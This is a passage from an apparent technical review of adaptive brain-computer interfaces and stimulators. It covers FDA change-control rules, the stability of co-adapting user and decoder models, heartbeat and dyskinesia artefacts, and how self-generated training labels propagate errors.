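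| A minor change to matters such as monitoring or labelling that doesn't affect safety or the soundness of the study | Include it in the annual report |

There is also an exception for emergencies. The FDA's *Changes or Modifications During the Conduct of a Clinical Investigation* (2001) explains how companies should choose between the first two routes. They start with a risk analysis, and if it reveals a new type of risk, they need approval before making the change. Software changes can fall under either route.

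Under these rules, a company would probably need approval before it switched on continuous learning in a device that began the trial with a fixed decoder, because the device could then train on its own errors, which is a new type of risk. Fixing a small bug might require only a notice. If the approved trial plan already describes nightly refits, each refit is arguably part of the plan and not a change to it. The FDA would then have reviewed the refitting procedure once, at the start, much as it does with a change control plan.

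A decision in August 2026 shows how the FDA can use this approach during a trial. The American company Paradromics is testing Connexus, an implant meant to restore communication to people with severe paralysis. Its decoder infers what the user intends, and separate software called Convey turns the result into text or computer commands. Paradromics (2026) announced that the FDA had agreed to let participants use Convey with personal devices connected to the internet.

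After completing an agreed process of deployment and testing, Paradromics can add compatible laptops, tablets and phones without asking the FDA about each one (Shryock, 2026, *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*). This resembles a change control plan, because the FDA has approved a way of making future changes instead of judging them individually.

The decision applies to the equipment at the far end of the system, and nothing in Shryock's account suggests that it gave Paradromics new freedom to retrain the decoder. The implant is still experimental, and the company says the trial's underlying model of clinical care hasn't changed. Swapping a laptop for a tablet is also much easier to test than refitting a decoder, because the tablet doesn't alter how the system interprets the user's brain activity.

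Other changes to the trial still need separate approval. In October, Paradromics announced that the FDA had approved an amendment that lets people take part even if they live more than four hours' drive from a trial site. Distance makes it harder for specialists to visit and recalibrate a device, so the amendment may make automatic updates more appealing. In November, Paradromics listed "adaptive neural decoding" among the aims of a new partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA. If this leads to a decoder that learns during use, the company will face the harder question that the August decision did not address.

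### What the FDA approved in Medtronic's stimulator

Medtronic's adaptive stimulator, which is approved for sale, shows how flexible a device can be without learning. According to its public summary of the evidence, the FDA approved the rule for adjusting the current, the patient's option to pause the adaptive mode, and the settings that a clinician can change, including the thresholds and the stimulation limits.

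A clinician can therefore change a patient's treatment substantially without changing the approved device. An American clinician could raise a patient's thresholds as far as Busch and colleagues did without asking the FDA, because the FDA approved the device with adjustable thresholds.

If the stimulator's software moved the thresholds by itself, Medtronic would probably need either a new application or a change control plan that covered this. Parts of the plan would be simpler to write than the spelling device's, since the software would change only one or two numbers and the clinician's limits would still cap the current. The acceptance test would be harder, because a stimulator has no list of right answers, while a spelling device can check a thousand letters overnight, and because some side effects take hours to appear. The trial behind the approval wouldn't help with this, because clinicians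 set the participants' thresholds.

### Why so few manufacturers use these plans

Manufacturers have been slow to adopt change control plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* by Patryk Dabek of the Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues. They searched FDA databases and found 794 AI-enabled devices that the agency had authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan.

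They also checked what each plan reported:

| Element | Share of the 43 plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the manufacturer will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The gaps are surprising because the FDA's guidance asks for all of these. The full plans may have been complete, with parts left out of the public documents. This would still be a problem for patients and clinicians, who have only the public documents. Among the plans that explained how the manufacturer would notify users, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 33% on a message in the device's interface. A revised manual would be of little use to someone who wakes up to find that their device behaves differently because its decoder changed overnight.

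Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had got plans authorised, so inexperience alone doesn't seem to explain the low uptake. They conclude that other barriers must exist, but they could not identify them.

Timing probably explains some of this. The first plan in the study dates from the third quarter of 2023, and the FDA didn't finalise its guidance until December 2024, so many of the 794 manufacturers applied before they knew exactly what a plan should contain. Others may not have planned any major changes.

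The rules may also discourage manufacturers from seeking advance approval. A company has to plan its future changes while still seeking approval for the first version, and changing the plan later generally requires another application. If the FDA and the company can't agree on the plan, the FDA may still authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan. A company in a hurry to reach patients therefore has a good reason to drop the plan and launch with a fixed algorithm.

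## Whether two learners in one loop settle or destabilise each other

A person and a decoder that are both learning may not settle into something that works, because each is correcting for the other while the other is also correcting. Anyone who lets a decoder learn during use, or approves its updates in advance, assumes that they will settle. Suppose a cursor travels 20% too far. The user pushes less hard and, at the same moment, the decoder lowers its gain (the factor by which it multiplies the signal), each by exactly enough to fix the problem alone. Together, the two corrections leave the cursor 17% short. Both then correct for the shortfall in the same way, and the cursor again travels 20% too far.

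### The simplest model

Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, reduces the problem to one number on each side. The target is at position $t$. The user responds with a signal $Et$, where $E$ is how strongly the user reacts. The decoder multiplies the signal by $D$, so the cursor lands at $DEt$. Each side has a cost:

$$c_{\text{user}} = (t-DEt)^2+\lambda E^2, \qquad c_{\text{decoder}} = (t-DEt)^2+\lambda D^2$$

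The first term is the squared error, which both the user and the decoder adapt to reduce. The second penalises effort. Strong signals tire the user, and the decoder's penalty discourages a large gain. The number $\lambda$ sets how much effort matters compared with accuracy.

After each attempt, both sides take a gradient step, which means that each changes its own number in the direction that lowers its own cost, and changes it more where the cost is steeper:

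$$E_{\text{new}} = E - a\,\frac{\partial c_{\text{user}}}{\partial E}, \qquad D_{\text{new}} = D - a\,\frac{\partial c_{\text{decoder}}}{\partial D}$$

The step size $a$ is the learning rate.

The pair has settled when neither side can lower its cost by a small change of its own, which is called an equilibrium. If $\lambda$ lies between 0 and $t^2$, there are two useful equilibria:

$$E = D = \pm\sqrt{1-\lambda/t^2}$$

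In the negative equilibrium, the user pushes left to go right and the decoder reverses the signal, which works just as well. If $\lambda$ is larger than $t^2$, the penalty for effort outweighs the benefit of accuracy, and the only equilibrium is $E = D = 0$, where the cursor doesn't move.

With $\lambda = 1/2$ and $t = 1$, the pair settles at $E = D \approx 0.71$. Near this point, each step multiplies any small deviation in $E$ or $D$ by $1-2a$, where $a$ is the step size. A step size of 0.3 gives a factor of 0.4, so deviations die out quickly. At 0.9 the factor is −0.8, so each correction overshoots, but by less each time. At 1.1 it is −1.2, and the overshoots grow. Small deviations therefore shrink only if the step size is between 0 and 1.

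With this penalty, $DE = 1/2$ at the equilibrium, so the cursor stops halfway to the target. A smaller penalty would bring the cursor closer, but Madduri's analysis suggests that removing the penalty would be a mistake.

### Losing stability without losing accuracy

Without penalties, every pair with $DE = 1$ puts the cursor exactly on the target. A strong signal with a low gain works as well as a weak signal with a high gain, so the equilibria form a curve. Madduri calls this case unstable, but it is more precisely neutral, because a deviation along the curve neither grows nor shrinks. Drifting along the curve is still dangerous because some parts of it are much less stable than others, as a worked example shows.

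Let $t = 1$ and let $e = 1-DE$ be the error. The gradient steps become

$$E_{\text{new}} = E+2aDe, \qquad D_{\text{new}} = D+2aEe$$

Multiplying these together and ignoring terms in $e^2$, which are tiny when the error is small, gives

$$e_{\text{new}} \approx \left[1-2a(E^2+D^2)\right]e$$

$D$ appears squared because the gain affects the cursor in two ways. A high gain steepens the cost function, which makes the user's corrections larger, and it also amplifies those corrections on their way to the cursor.

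| Decoder gain $D$ | User signal $E$ | Error multiplied by, if $a = 0.3$ | Error multiplied by, if $a = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | −0.37 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.55 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −4.47 | −0.82 |

Suppose the user gradually relaxes and sends a signal half as strong, while the decoder doubles its gain to compensate. The cursor stays on target, so a record of its accuracy would show no problem. But a step size of 0.3, which was safe at the start, is now unstable, and the next small slip sets off growing overcorrections.

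The table below follows a 2% slip using the full equations, with $a = 0.3$.

| Updates since the slip | Starting near $D = 2$ | Starting near $D = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% too far | 2% too far |
| 1 | 3% short | 9% short |
| 2 | 5% too far | 40% too far |
| 3 | 7% short | 174% short (the wrong direction) |
| 4 | 11% too far | 632% too far |
| 9 | 79% short | Out of control |
| 15 | 3% short | Out of control |

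The pair that starts near $D = 2$ eventually recovers, because the large swings happen to bring $D$ and $E$ closer together, to values where the same step size is stable again. Before it recovers, however, a user's robotic arm could miss by 79%.

In this model, freezing the decoder at $D = 2$ when the swings begin doesn't stop them, because the user is still learning and the factor only changes from −1.55 to −1.4. The device would have to return to an earlier decoder with a lower gain. A real person would probably notice that the cursor had become twitchy and make smaller corrections, but the model's user has a fixed step size.

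A limit on total change helps. The hypothetical spelling device in the previous section could change its weights by at most 30% from those fitted in the clinic. A similar limit here would stop the gain at 1.3, where errors still shrink quickly.

A small penalty also works, but reducing it to bring the cursor closer to the target makes imbalances last longer. With $a = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a small imbalance between $D$ and $E$ halves in five or six updates, and the cursor falls 10% short of the target. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it falls only 1% short, but the imbalance takes about 57 updates to halve.

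Madduri lists several weaknesses of this very simple model. Both learning rates stay constant, and learning happens only from one attempt to the next. The model also assumes that the user can work out which change would lower their cost, which Madduri concedes is debatable. In a more plausible version, each side tries small random changes and uses the results to estimate which way to adjust. Simulations of this version also settled at the predicted equilibria.

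### How fast the device should learn

Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues (2017), in *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem*, studied a similar pair of linear learners that share one measure of error. In their simulations, the two could easily stall or get out of step with each other, but they settled quickly across a broad range of settings. This range lay at medium learning rates for the machine and depended little on the human. In an experiment where people controlled a distorted cursor, medium rates likewise produced the best performance and received the best ratings.

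If this finding holds for other interfaces, it would help designers, who can choose the device's learning rate but not the user's. However, a medium rate in one system may be fast in another, so engineers can't simply copy the rate from one system to another.

Even if the user doesn't change at all, faster learning leaves a larger lasting error, though it settles sooner. Hsieh and Shanechi (2018), in *Optimizing the learning rate for adaptive estimation of neural encoding models*, derived formulas for this trade-off, which SmoothBatch also faces. An engineer can use the formulas to find the fastest learning rate that keeps the error below a chosen maximum, or the most accurate rate that settles by a chosen deadline.

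Hsieh and Shanechi tested their method in simulations of implants. They treated the link between intention and brain activity as essentially fixed while the decoder learns, reasoning that the decoder needs minutes and the brain takes days to change much. This assumption is reasonable for an initial calibration but less safe for a device that learns for months, because the user has time to change too.

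Dangi and colleagues (2013) also analysed how quickly adaptive decoders converge, and checked their predictions in experiments with monkeys. According to Madduri, both they and Hsieh and Shanechi assessed the stability of the decoder alone. A decoder found stable on its own can still be unstable with a particular user, as in the pair with $D = 2$.

In *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, Merel, Fox and colleagues (2013) improved co-adaptation in simulations with an update rule that allows for changes in the user. A simpler method is to take turns. *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography* describes keeping the decoder fixed for about 15 minutes while the user learns. The user then behaves as consistently as possible for another 15 minutes while the device collects data for a new decoder. The researchers recalibrated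 daily, or when the user stopped improving. Taking turns prevents the double correction in the cursor example, but it requires users to keep their behaviour consistent while the device collects data. The fixed decoder that Merel and colleagues proposed in 2015 goes further and leaves the user as the only learner.

### Settling in the wrong place

A loop can be stable and still serve its user badly. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) showed how this can happen in three experiments, each with 20 people, reported in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*.

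Each participant moved a mouse or used a touchscreen to make a bar on a display as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the participant's action and on a number set by the machine, which the participant could not see. The machine had its own quantity to minimise, which the researchers designed so that the two goals were neither the same nor completely opposed.

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient steps at seven speeds. At the slowest speed, the pair settled at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own action. At the fastest, they settled at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one side, in this case the person, leads by choosing the action that will work best once the other has responded. The machine reacted so quickly that people could take its reaction into account, and so they did better.

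If both sides learn by taking gradient steps, as the simple model assumes, changing their speeds can affect whether they settle but not where the equilibria are. Chasnov and colleagues point out that their result could not have occurred if people had been learning that way. People instead seem to have found their best response to whatever the machine was doing, at least in a task where they controlled one number and a bar showed exactly how well they were doing.

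In the second experiment, the machine estimated how each person responded to it and chose its own rule accordingly. This also favoured the person. The third experiment is more worrying. The machine repeatedly tried two slightly different rules for reacting to the person, measured which better met its own objective, and moved in that direction. The outcome shifted to the machine's optimum, which was worse for the person. People still made the best choice available to them, but the machine had changed what was available. This method required no information about what they wanted.

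These experiments did not use brain-computer interfaces, and the researchers deliberately built in the conflict of goals. But a decoder's training measure never exactly matches what its user cares about. Suppose a company trained a speech decoder to minimise how often people correct its sentences. The decoder might achieve this by decoding short, common phrases well and everything else badly, until its user gave up trying to say anything unusual. The loop would then have settled, and the company would record few corrections.

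### Fourteen people following a moving target

The most direct test of the simple model used muscle signals. Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Computational framework to predict and shape human–machine interactions*, and the thesis describes the experiment in detail. According to Gillam's *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (2026), Meta's Reality Labs Research helped fund the study, and one of the study's two senior researchers advises Meta Reality Labs. Meta has a commercial interest in the subject because it makes a wristband that reads muscle signals.

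Fourteen people without movement disorders wore 64 electrodes on one forearm. They tried to keep a cursor on a target that moved unpredictably around a screen. Each person did 16 five-minute trials, and the decoder started each trial with random weights. The researchers programmed it to update every 20 seconds, but it actually updated about every 18.

At each update, the decoder calculated the weights that would have worked best over the previous 20 seconds, with a penalty for large weights. It then blended them with the old weights, as SmoothBatch does. The share of the old weights in the blend, $b$, was 0.75 for slow updating and 0.25 for fast updating. The researchers also compared two penalties and two sets of starting weights.

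| Comparison | Effect on how much tracking improved during a trial |
|---|---|
| Slow or fast updating | Slow updating was better ($p = 0.0001$) |
| High or low penalty | No significant difference ($p = 0.33$) |
| Two random starting decoders | No significant difference ($p = 0.67$) |

$p$ is the probability of a difference at least this large if update speed had no effect. With 14 people, the lowest value this test can give is 0.0001, and it gives that value only if all 14 improved more with slow updating.

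The result is therefore very consistent, but it doesn't prove that two learners were destabilising each other. Fast updating also makes a decoder noisier. If the weights calculated from each 20-second batch contain independent random errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance in the blended decoder eventually becomes

$$\frac{1-b}{1+b}\,\sigma^2$$

The variance of the random error in the weights is $0.14\sigma^2$ for slow updating and $0.60\sigma^2$ for fast updating, so the typical error is about twice as large with fast updating. This would be true even if the user never learned anything. Madduri also mentions random fluctuations in muscle activity as a possible explanation.

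In pilot tests, the researchers tried an intermediate setting, $b = 0.5$, and found no significant difference between it and slow updating. Only the fastest setting made control worse. This fits the broad range of workable rates that Müller and colleagues found. The main experiment therefore compared a setting the researchers already expected to fail with one they expected to work.

### How the users changed

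To see what the users were doing, Madduri estimated each person's "encoder" for every 20-second period. The encoder is a table of numbers that predicts the 64 muscle signals from the target's position and speed and the cursor's errors. The estimates captured much of what people did, as cursor positions reconstructed from them matched the real ones with an average $R^2$ of 0.72.

The encoders changed less and less as each trial went on. They changed less overall when the decoder updated quickly than when it updated slowly. Madduri suggests that the fast decoder may have changed too quickly for people to match it. When the decoder updated slowly, the person and the decoder came closer to the combination that would track the target perfectly.

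The penalty on the decoder had a side effect that the model predicts. If the two sides have different penalties, the model settles where

$$\lambda_{\text{user}}E^2=\lambda_{\text{decoder}}D^2$$

A higher penalty on the decoder therefore lowers the gain and makes the user work harder. In the experiment, a tenfold increase in the penalty did produce smaller decoder weights and larger encoders, with no significant effect on tracking. But the users' extra effort didn't fully make up for the lower gain, so the cursor moved more slowly. With the low penalty, some users relaxed, some kept up their effort and got a faster cursor, and others did a bit of both.

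This matters for safety because the penalty is supposed to keep the loop stable. A healthy student can easily contract a forearm a little harder for five minutes, but someone with ALS who uses an interface all day might find the same extra effort exhausting. Measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Whether the data can show that a user learned

Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that these data do not isolate the user's learning. The encoder estimate depends both on how the user reacts and on the situations the user faces, which the decoder affects. A change in the estimate may therefore come from the decoder.

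For example, suppose a user pushes with 1 unit of force per centimetre of error, up to a maximum of 2 units. When errors are about 1 cm, a straight-line fit gives 1 unit per centimetre. When a bad decoder produces errors of 4 cm, the user pushes with 2 units and the fit gives 0.5 units per centimetre. The estimated encoder has halved, although the user is still following the same rule.

Waggoner also proves that the reverse can happen. Let $x_s$ be the situation at moment $s$, and suppose the user's true encoder is $E^*+\Delta_s$, where $\Delta_s$ is a change in strategy. The fit will still return $E^*$ if the changes cancel out over the period:

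$$\sum_s \Delta_s x_s x_s^{\top} = 0$$

A user who changes and a user who doesn't can then produce identical estimates.

The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. If a user changes strategy once and keeps the new one throughout a 20-second period, the estimate will miss the change only if the situations where it matters don't arise in that period. The target's path also added some variation to the experiment that didn't depend on the decoder.

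There is other evidence that the users learned. They tracked the target better in the second half of the session than in the first. Both halves used the same settings, and the decoder went back to random weights before every trial, so the improvement probably came from the users. The data can't establish how they learned or how quickly, and the model can't predict which decoders will be safe without both.

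Waggoner accepts the findings about the person and decoder as a combined system, so the advantage of slow updating still holds. To separate the two learners, researchers could add small random changes to the decoder and watch how the user responds. Because these changes don't depend on the user's earlier behaviour, they would help show whether the user has adopted a new strategy or is responding to a new situation. Waggoner also suggests longer experiments without frequent resets, and models that put more restrictions on how a user can learn.

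Random changes would be easy to add to a cursor task, but in a device someone depends on, they would need the same precautions as the deliberate experiments in Zhou and Basu's decoder.

### A theorem that assumes the user improves

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces*, present a "closed-loop convergence theorem" that might seem to settle the matter. It concerns mutual information, which measures how much the recorded signal reveals about what the user intends. The theorem assumes that feedback helps the user to produce more distinguishable brain activity, so that the expected information never falls from one step to the next:

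$$\mathbb{E}[MI_{t+1}] \ge \mathbb{E}[MI_t]$$

The amount of information never falls over time, and it has an upper limit because the sensors can only pick up so much, so it must eventually level off. Under the theorem, accuracy cannot end up higher than the best possible decoder would achieve with the available signal.

The theorem's result depends almost entirely on an assumption about whether feedback makes the user's signals better or worse, which is the main thing one would want to find out about two learners. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the result describes ideal conditions, and that information may fall or oscillate if the feedback is poor or the signals drift.

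Even if the assumption is true, the conclusion is only an upper limit on accuracy. A device that chooses among four commands at random, and is right 25% of the time, stays within that limit.

The user's signal can also carry information about the target while the user and decoder still miss it. Suppose the target in the simple model is to the left or right. As long as $E$ isn't zero, the signal shows which side the target is on, so the information stays constant and the assumption holds. Yet the pair that started near $D = 3$ missed by 632% after four updates. A manufacturer who cited this theorem as evidence that a learning decoder is safe would still have to show that the decoder and the user don't overcorrect.

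### From muscles to implants

Implant designers can probably learn more from the muscle experiment about what to test than about which settings to use. The experiment has the same basic structure as an implant system, but its participants had a lifetime of practice at moving their forearms. Madduri notes that learning a new interface can take hours or days, depending on the type of signal.

In the simple model, the decoder can update faster without destabilising the loop if the user learns more slowly. If the two have different step sizes and start at $E = D = 1$ with no penalties, errors shrink as long as the step sizes add up to less than 1. This might explain why many of the best adaptive algorithms for implants update quickly without the problems that fast updating caused here. Madduri suggests that experience may also play a part, because people with implants have often practised for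 a long time, while the 14 participants were new to the task.

The experiment also left out much of what makes implants difficult. The electrodes stayed in place for a single session, so there was little time for drift. The decoder always had the target's position, so it didn't have to infer what the user intended. With a new random decoder every five minutes, nobody could build a lasting skill or move gradually into a fragile combination like $D = 2$ and $E = 1/2$.

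The evidence from implants is reassuring about slow changes. Dadarlat and colleagues report that occasional decoder updates produce signs of skill similar to those seen with a fixed decoder, even when the recorded signals gradually change. They also warn that, in models, the loop can become unstable if the user's and the algorithm's learning rates are badly matched. Engineers could check a particular implant for this instability by testing several update speeds with the same person over weeks, and by recording the decoder's gain and the user's effort as well as accuracy.

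The model is much less informative about stimulators, because it assumes a learner who can see the error and tries to reduce it. A patient with Parkinson's disease normally can't see their beta power or correct it on purpose.

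## Whether the device is learning from the brain or from artefacts and its own errors

A stimulator that registers a heartbeat as beta power will adjust the current, as programmed, for a brain state that doesn't exist. A decoder that learns can do more lasting damage, because each update stores the mistake in its weights.

### A stimulator that followed a heartbeat

In *Being Guided by Your Brain or by Your Heart?*, Sousa and Tinkhauser (2025) describe a 41-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whom they assessed in Bern for Medtronic's adaptive stimulation. His pulse generator was in the left side of his chest, out of the way of his right-handed tennis forehand but close to his heart. The clinicians chose a rhythm at about 12 Hz as the feedback signal, but the live recording showed regular peaks at 89 a minute, which is a normal heart rate.

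The heart's electrical field can leak into the recording. In single-threshold mode, the peaks from heartbeats repeatedly triggered stimulation. In this mode, the current jumps towards its upper limit almost as soon as the signal crosses the threshold. The device skipped some heartbeats only because it briefly ignores the signal after each burst of stimulation.

To check where the peaks came from, the clinicians asked the man to raise both arms, which moves the generator away from the heart. The peaks shrank, then grew again when he lowered his arms. Beta rhythms also weaken when people move, so the test is most convincing when the recording shows peaks that match the pulse. The clinicians also asked him to take a deep breath and hold it, which weakens the heart's electrical field, and the peaks became smaller and less frequent. Not every patient can do this second test.

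The problem is harder to see in dual-threshold mode, where the device averages the signal over 1.2 seconds instead of 0.1. At 89 beats a minute there is a heartbeat every 0.67 seconds, so nearly every average includes one or two beats, and the reading is too high but shows no separate peaks. When the man raised his arms in this mode, the reading fell slowly and the current fell with it. Sousa and Tinkhauser recommend testing in single-threshold mode, where the peaks are visible.

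Long-term recordings could hide the artefact completely. The device's log stores ten-minute averages, and each would cover about 890 of this man's heartbeats. The daily pattern would also look right, because beta power and heart activity both tend to fall at night, rise during the day and increase with exercise. Clinicians use this log to set the thresholds, so they could tune the device to the heart without noticing.

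Surgeons can reduce the risk by placing the generator on the right, but Sousa and Tinkhauser note that heartbeat artefacts sometimes appear there too.

### When more current makes the artefact worse

The rise in current presumably didn't change the man's heartbeat, so the error in Bern had no obvious way to reinforce itself. An error caused by involuntary movement might. Busch and colleagues suspect a loop in which dyskinesia creates an artefact that registers as high beta power, the device raises the current, and the dyskinesia gets worse.

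They confirmed only part of this loop. Four of their eight patients had periods of dyskinesia during the adjustment phase, even though the stimulation was following the signal properly. A live recording from one of the eight showed that walking raised power across a wide range of frequencies, mostly because of artefact. The current rose while the patient walked and fell after they stopped. The recording did not show the extra current causing more movement and a larger artefact, so the full loop is plausible but unconfirmed.

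A simple equation shows why the strength of the loop matters. Let $x$ be the size of the false signal and $d$ the part that comes directly from a disturbance, such as a bout of dyskinesia. The loop gain $L$ is the share of the false signal that comes back after one trip around the loop, through higher current, more movement and more artefact:

$$x_{\text{next}} = d + Lx$$

The values of $L$ below are illustrative and do not come from any patient.

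| Trips around the loop | False signal if $L = 0.5$ | False signal if $L = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d$ | $d$ |
| 2 | $1.5d$ | $2.2d$ |
| 3 | $1.75d$ | $3.64d$ |
| 4 | $1.88d$ | $5.37d$ |
| 5 | $1.94d$ | $7.44d$ |
| Eventually | Settles at $2d$ | Grows until the current meets its upper limit |

If $L$ is between 0 and 1, the false signal settles at $d/(1-L)$. When adaptive stimulation works as intended, $L$ is negative, because more current lowers beta power. An artefact that rises with the current is dangerous because it turns this correcting loop into an amplifying one.

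With $L = 1.2$, the false signal can also outlast its cause. If the stimulation limit caps the part that feeds back at $4d$, the false signal climbs to $5d$. When the original disturbance ends, the signal drops only to $4d$ and stays there, because the current is now producing enough movement to sustain itself. Medtronic's dual-threshold rule is nonlinear, unlike this equation, but it could get stuck in a similar way, because the signal has to pass the upper threshold to raise the current but only has to stay above the lower one to keep it from coming down.

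In the patient with the walking artefact, Busch and colleagues took three measures:

- They used the signal from the right side of the brain only, because it picked up less artefact. This reduces both $d$ and $L$, but stimulation on the left then can't follow the left side's own signal.
- They lowered the upper stimulation limit, to reduce dyskinesia caused by the stimulation itself. This caps the damage, and it breaks the loop if the new limit is too low to provoke movement.
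- They made the device wait until the signal had been high for 3.6 seconds before raising the current. This screens out brief artefacts, but a ten-minute walk would still get through.

They also suggest that future devices could reject outlying readings, or that surgeons could mount the generator on the skull, where it may pick up much less artefact.

### How one wrong label spreads

When a decoder labels its own training data, an error can become a training label in the next update. Suppose a man who writes by attempted handwriting tries to write the name of his friend Marv. The decoder assigns a 60% probability to the last letter being "v" and 40% to "y". The language model rates "Mary" as ten times as likely as "Marv", so the combined odds favour "Mary" by 4 to 0.6, and "Mary" appears on the screen.

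If the man doesn't correct it, "Mary" becomes the training label. Suppose, again for illustration, that each update moves the decoder's probabilities a quarter of the way towards the label.

| Times the decoder has trained on "Mary" | Decoder's probability of "v" when he writes "Marv" | System's confidence in "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 87% |
| 1 | 45% | 92% |
| 2 | 34% | 95% |
| 3 | 25% | 97% |

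At first, the decoder reads the letter correctly and the language model changes it to a wrong one. After one update, the decoder makes the error even without the language model. The system also becomes more confident with each repetition, so training only on confident outputs would not exclude this error.

If the man had changed "Mary" to "Marv" every time from the beginning, he would have needed to do so six times before the right name appeared without his help. But he also writes words such as "very" and "have", which the language model will usually label correctly, and these would help correct the decoder's reading of "v". Errors are therefore most likely to persist in words that the user writes often but that are rare in the language model's training text, such as names, dialect and private jokes.

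The language model also makes errors harder to notice. For example, T15, the man with the home speech interface, marked the sentence "thank you and i will have this later" as having a wrong word. Nobody else could tell from the text that anything was wrong, and a tired user might miss it too. Khajehnejad and colleagues want researchers to test how much of a decoder's accuracy comes from the brain signals and how much from the language model. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) adds that language models lower error rates but make it less clear who said what.

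### How much wrong labels cost

Fan and colleagues replayed T5's handwriting recordings from days 28 to 228 to measure how much worse his self-recalibrating decoder performed than one trained on the sentences he had actually been copying.

| Training labels | Wrong words |
|---|---|
| None (decoder left fixed) | 23.15% |
| Sentences chosen by the language model | 3.68% |
| The true sentences | 2.05% |

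Wrong labels therefore raised T5's error rate by about 1.6 percentage points, while not recalibrating would have raised it by more than 20. Before any correction of the final text, the decoder got 4.80% of characters wrong when it trained on the language model's corrections, compared with 19.22% when it trained on its own uncorrected output. The language model can hide errors, but on the sentences T5 copied it removed far more errors than it introduced.

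Fan and colleagues also tested the effect of label errors by training the decoder on the true sentences with letters randomly replaced, inserted and deleted. The decoder's errors rose almost in proportion to the errors in the labels, but the errors left after language-model correction rose much more slowly. The researchers conclude that label quality is unlikely to be a major concern in practice, because future implants should be more accurate and people will use them often enough to keep drift small between updates.

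Random mistakes are the easiest kind for a decoder to tolerate, though. If "v" turns into a different letter each time, the effects of the wrong labels partly cancel out. They add up if "Marv" turns into "Mary" every time, because each wrong label trains the decoder to read "v" as "y". A language model is likely to make consistent mistakes like this, and the experiment provides little evidence about their effect.

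One way to limit the damage is to let only part of the decoder learn. In *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding*, Feghhi, Kaasyap and colleagues (2025) used recordings of a person with ALS attempting to speak. After each sentence, their method makes 64 altered copies of the recording, hides different stretches of each, and takes one training step towards the language model's version of the sentence. It changes only the decoder's input layer, partly because adapting a whole network to its own labels can quickly make it worse.

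This protection can reduce accuracy. When Fan and colleagues froze the main body of T5's network and updated only its input layer, character errors rose from 4.80% to 7.00%. They also found that training too much on imperfect labels eventually raised the error rate at every learning rate they used.

### When the user's corrections get into the data

Asking the user to confirm each label is slower but adds information that the decoder doesn't have. When Card and colleagues retrained T15's speech decoder from scratch, they used only prompted sentences and sentences that he had confirmed. He changed 12.7% of the words in the 23,566 sentences he corrected, and without his corrections those words would have been wrong labels.

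Their study didn't compare decoders trained with and without his confirmations. The closest evidence is Fan and colleagues' comparison with the true sentences, which shows the most T5 could have gained from perfectly careful confirmation. The gain would probably be larger in ordinary conversation, where the language model makes more errors. Confirmation also introduces a bias. T15 left about a third of his sentences as "mostly correct" or "incorrect", and excluding them from training removes examples of what the decoder tends to get wrong.

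With a cursor, users can correct the labels without doing anything extra. Wilson and colleagues simulated 60 days of drift and compared average times to reach a target on the last day.

| Method | Average time on day 60 |
|---|---|
| Fixed decoder | 9.57 s |
| Inferred targets, one update from day 0 to day 60 | 7.91 s |
| Inferred targets, updated every day | 1.50 s |
| Known targets, updated every day | 1.54 s |

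The decoder updated daily with labels it inferred did as well as the one given the true labels. A decoder updated daily by aligning signals, without using targets, took about twice as long, and on some days the simulated user could barely control the cursor.

To find out why, Wilson and colleagues let alignment errors build up until the decoder was at least 70 degrees out of line with the simulated brain signals, then gave each method more and more data. Alignment could at best avoid adding new errors, but the methods that inferred targets brought the error far below its starting level.

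Their explanation is that a user who sees the cursor going the wrong way steers against it. The cursor usually reaches the target eventually, so the decoder can infer from its path where the user wanted to go. On old recordings, where nobody could react to the new decoder, inferred targets failed as badly as alignment once the signals had changed a lot. In the earlier equation, the user's steering keeps $L$ below 1.

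This works only while the user has some control. In the simulations, an older method that learned only from completed selections got much worse when the signals were weak, because the user completed too few selections. If nobody corrects a "Mary", the decoder has no such path to learn from.

Some researchers instead try to filter out bad labels. *CFSPMNet* (2026) describes a decoder for stroke patients who imagine movements while wearing scalp electrodes. It accepts a label only if the prediction is confident and the brain activity resembles both a pattern shared across people and the patient's own pattern. The second condition is meant to catch predictions that are confident but wrong, which the decoder can make from a damaged brain's signals. It might also exclude some artefacts, but it could reject good data as a patient recovers and their brain activity changes.

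If errors keep building up, the decoder may collapse and give the same few answers whatever the input. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a general machine-learning paper, points out that collapse is hard to recognise without true labels, because the inputs might really come mostly from a few classes. A speech decoder's output could look much the same whether it had collapsed or its user had spent the afternoon answering yes-or-no questions.

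### Using the brain's error signal as a reward

When people notice a mistake, their brain activity changes in a characteristic way within about half a second. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews more than a decade of work on these signals, called error-related potentials. A device that detects one can undo its last action, or treat the signal as a negative reward and learn to avoid that action in future. The user would then not have to press a button or check a sentence.

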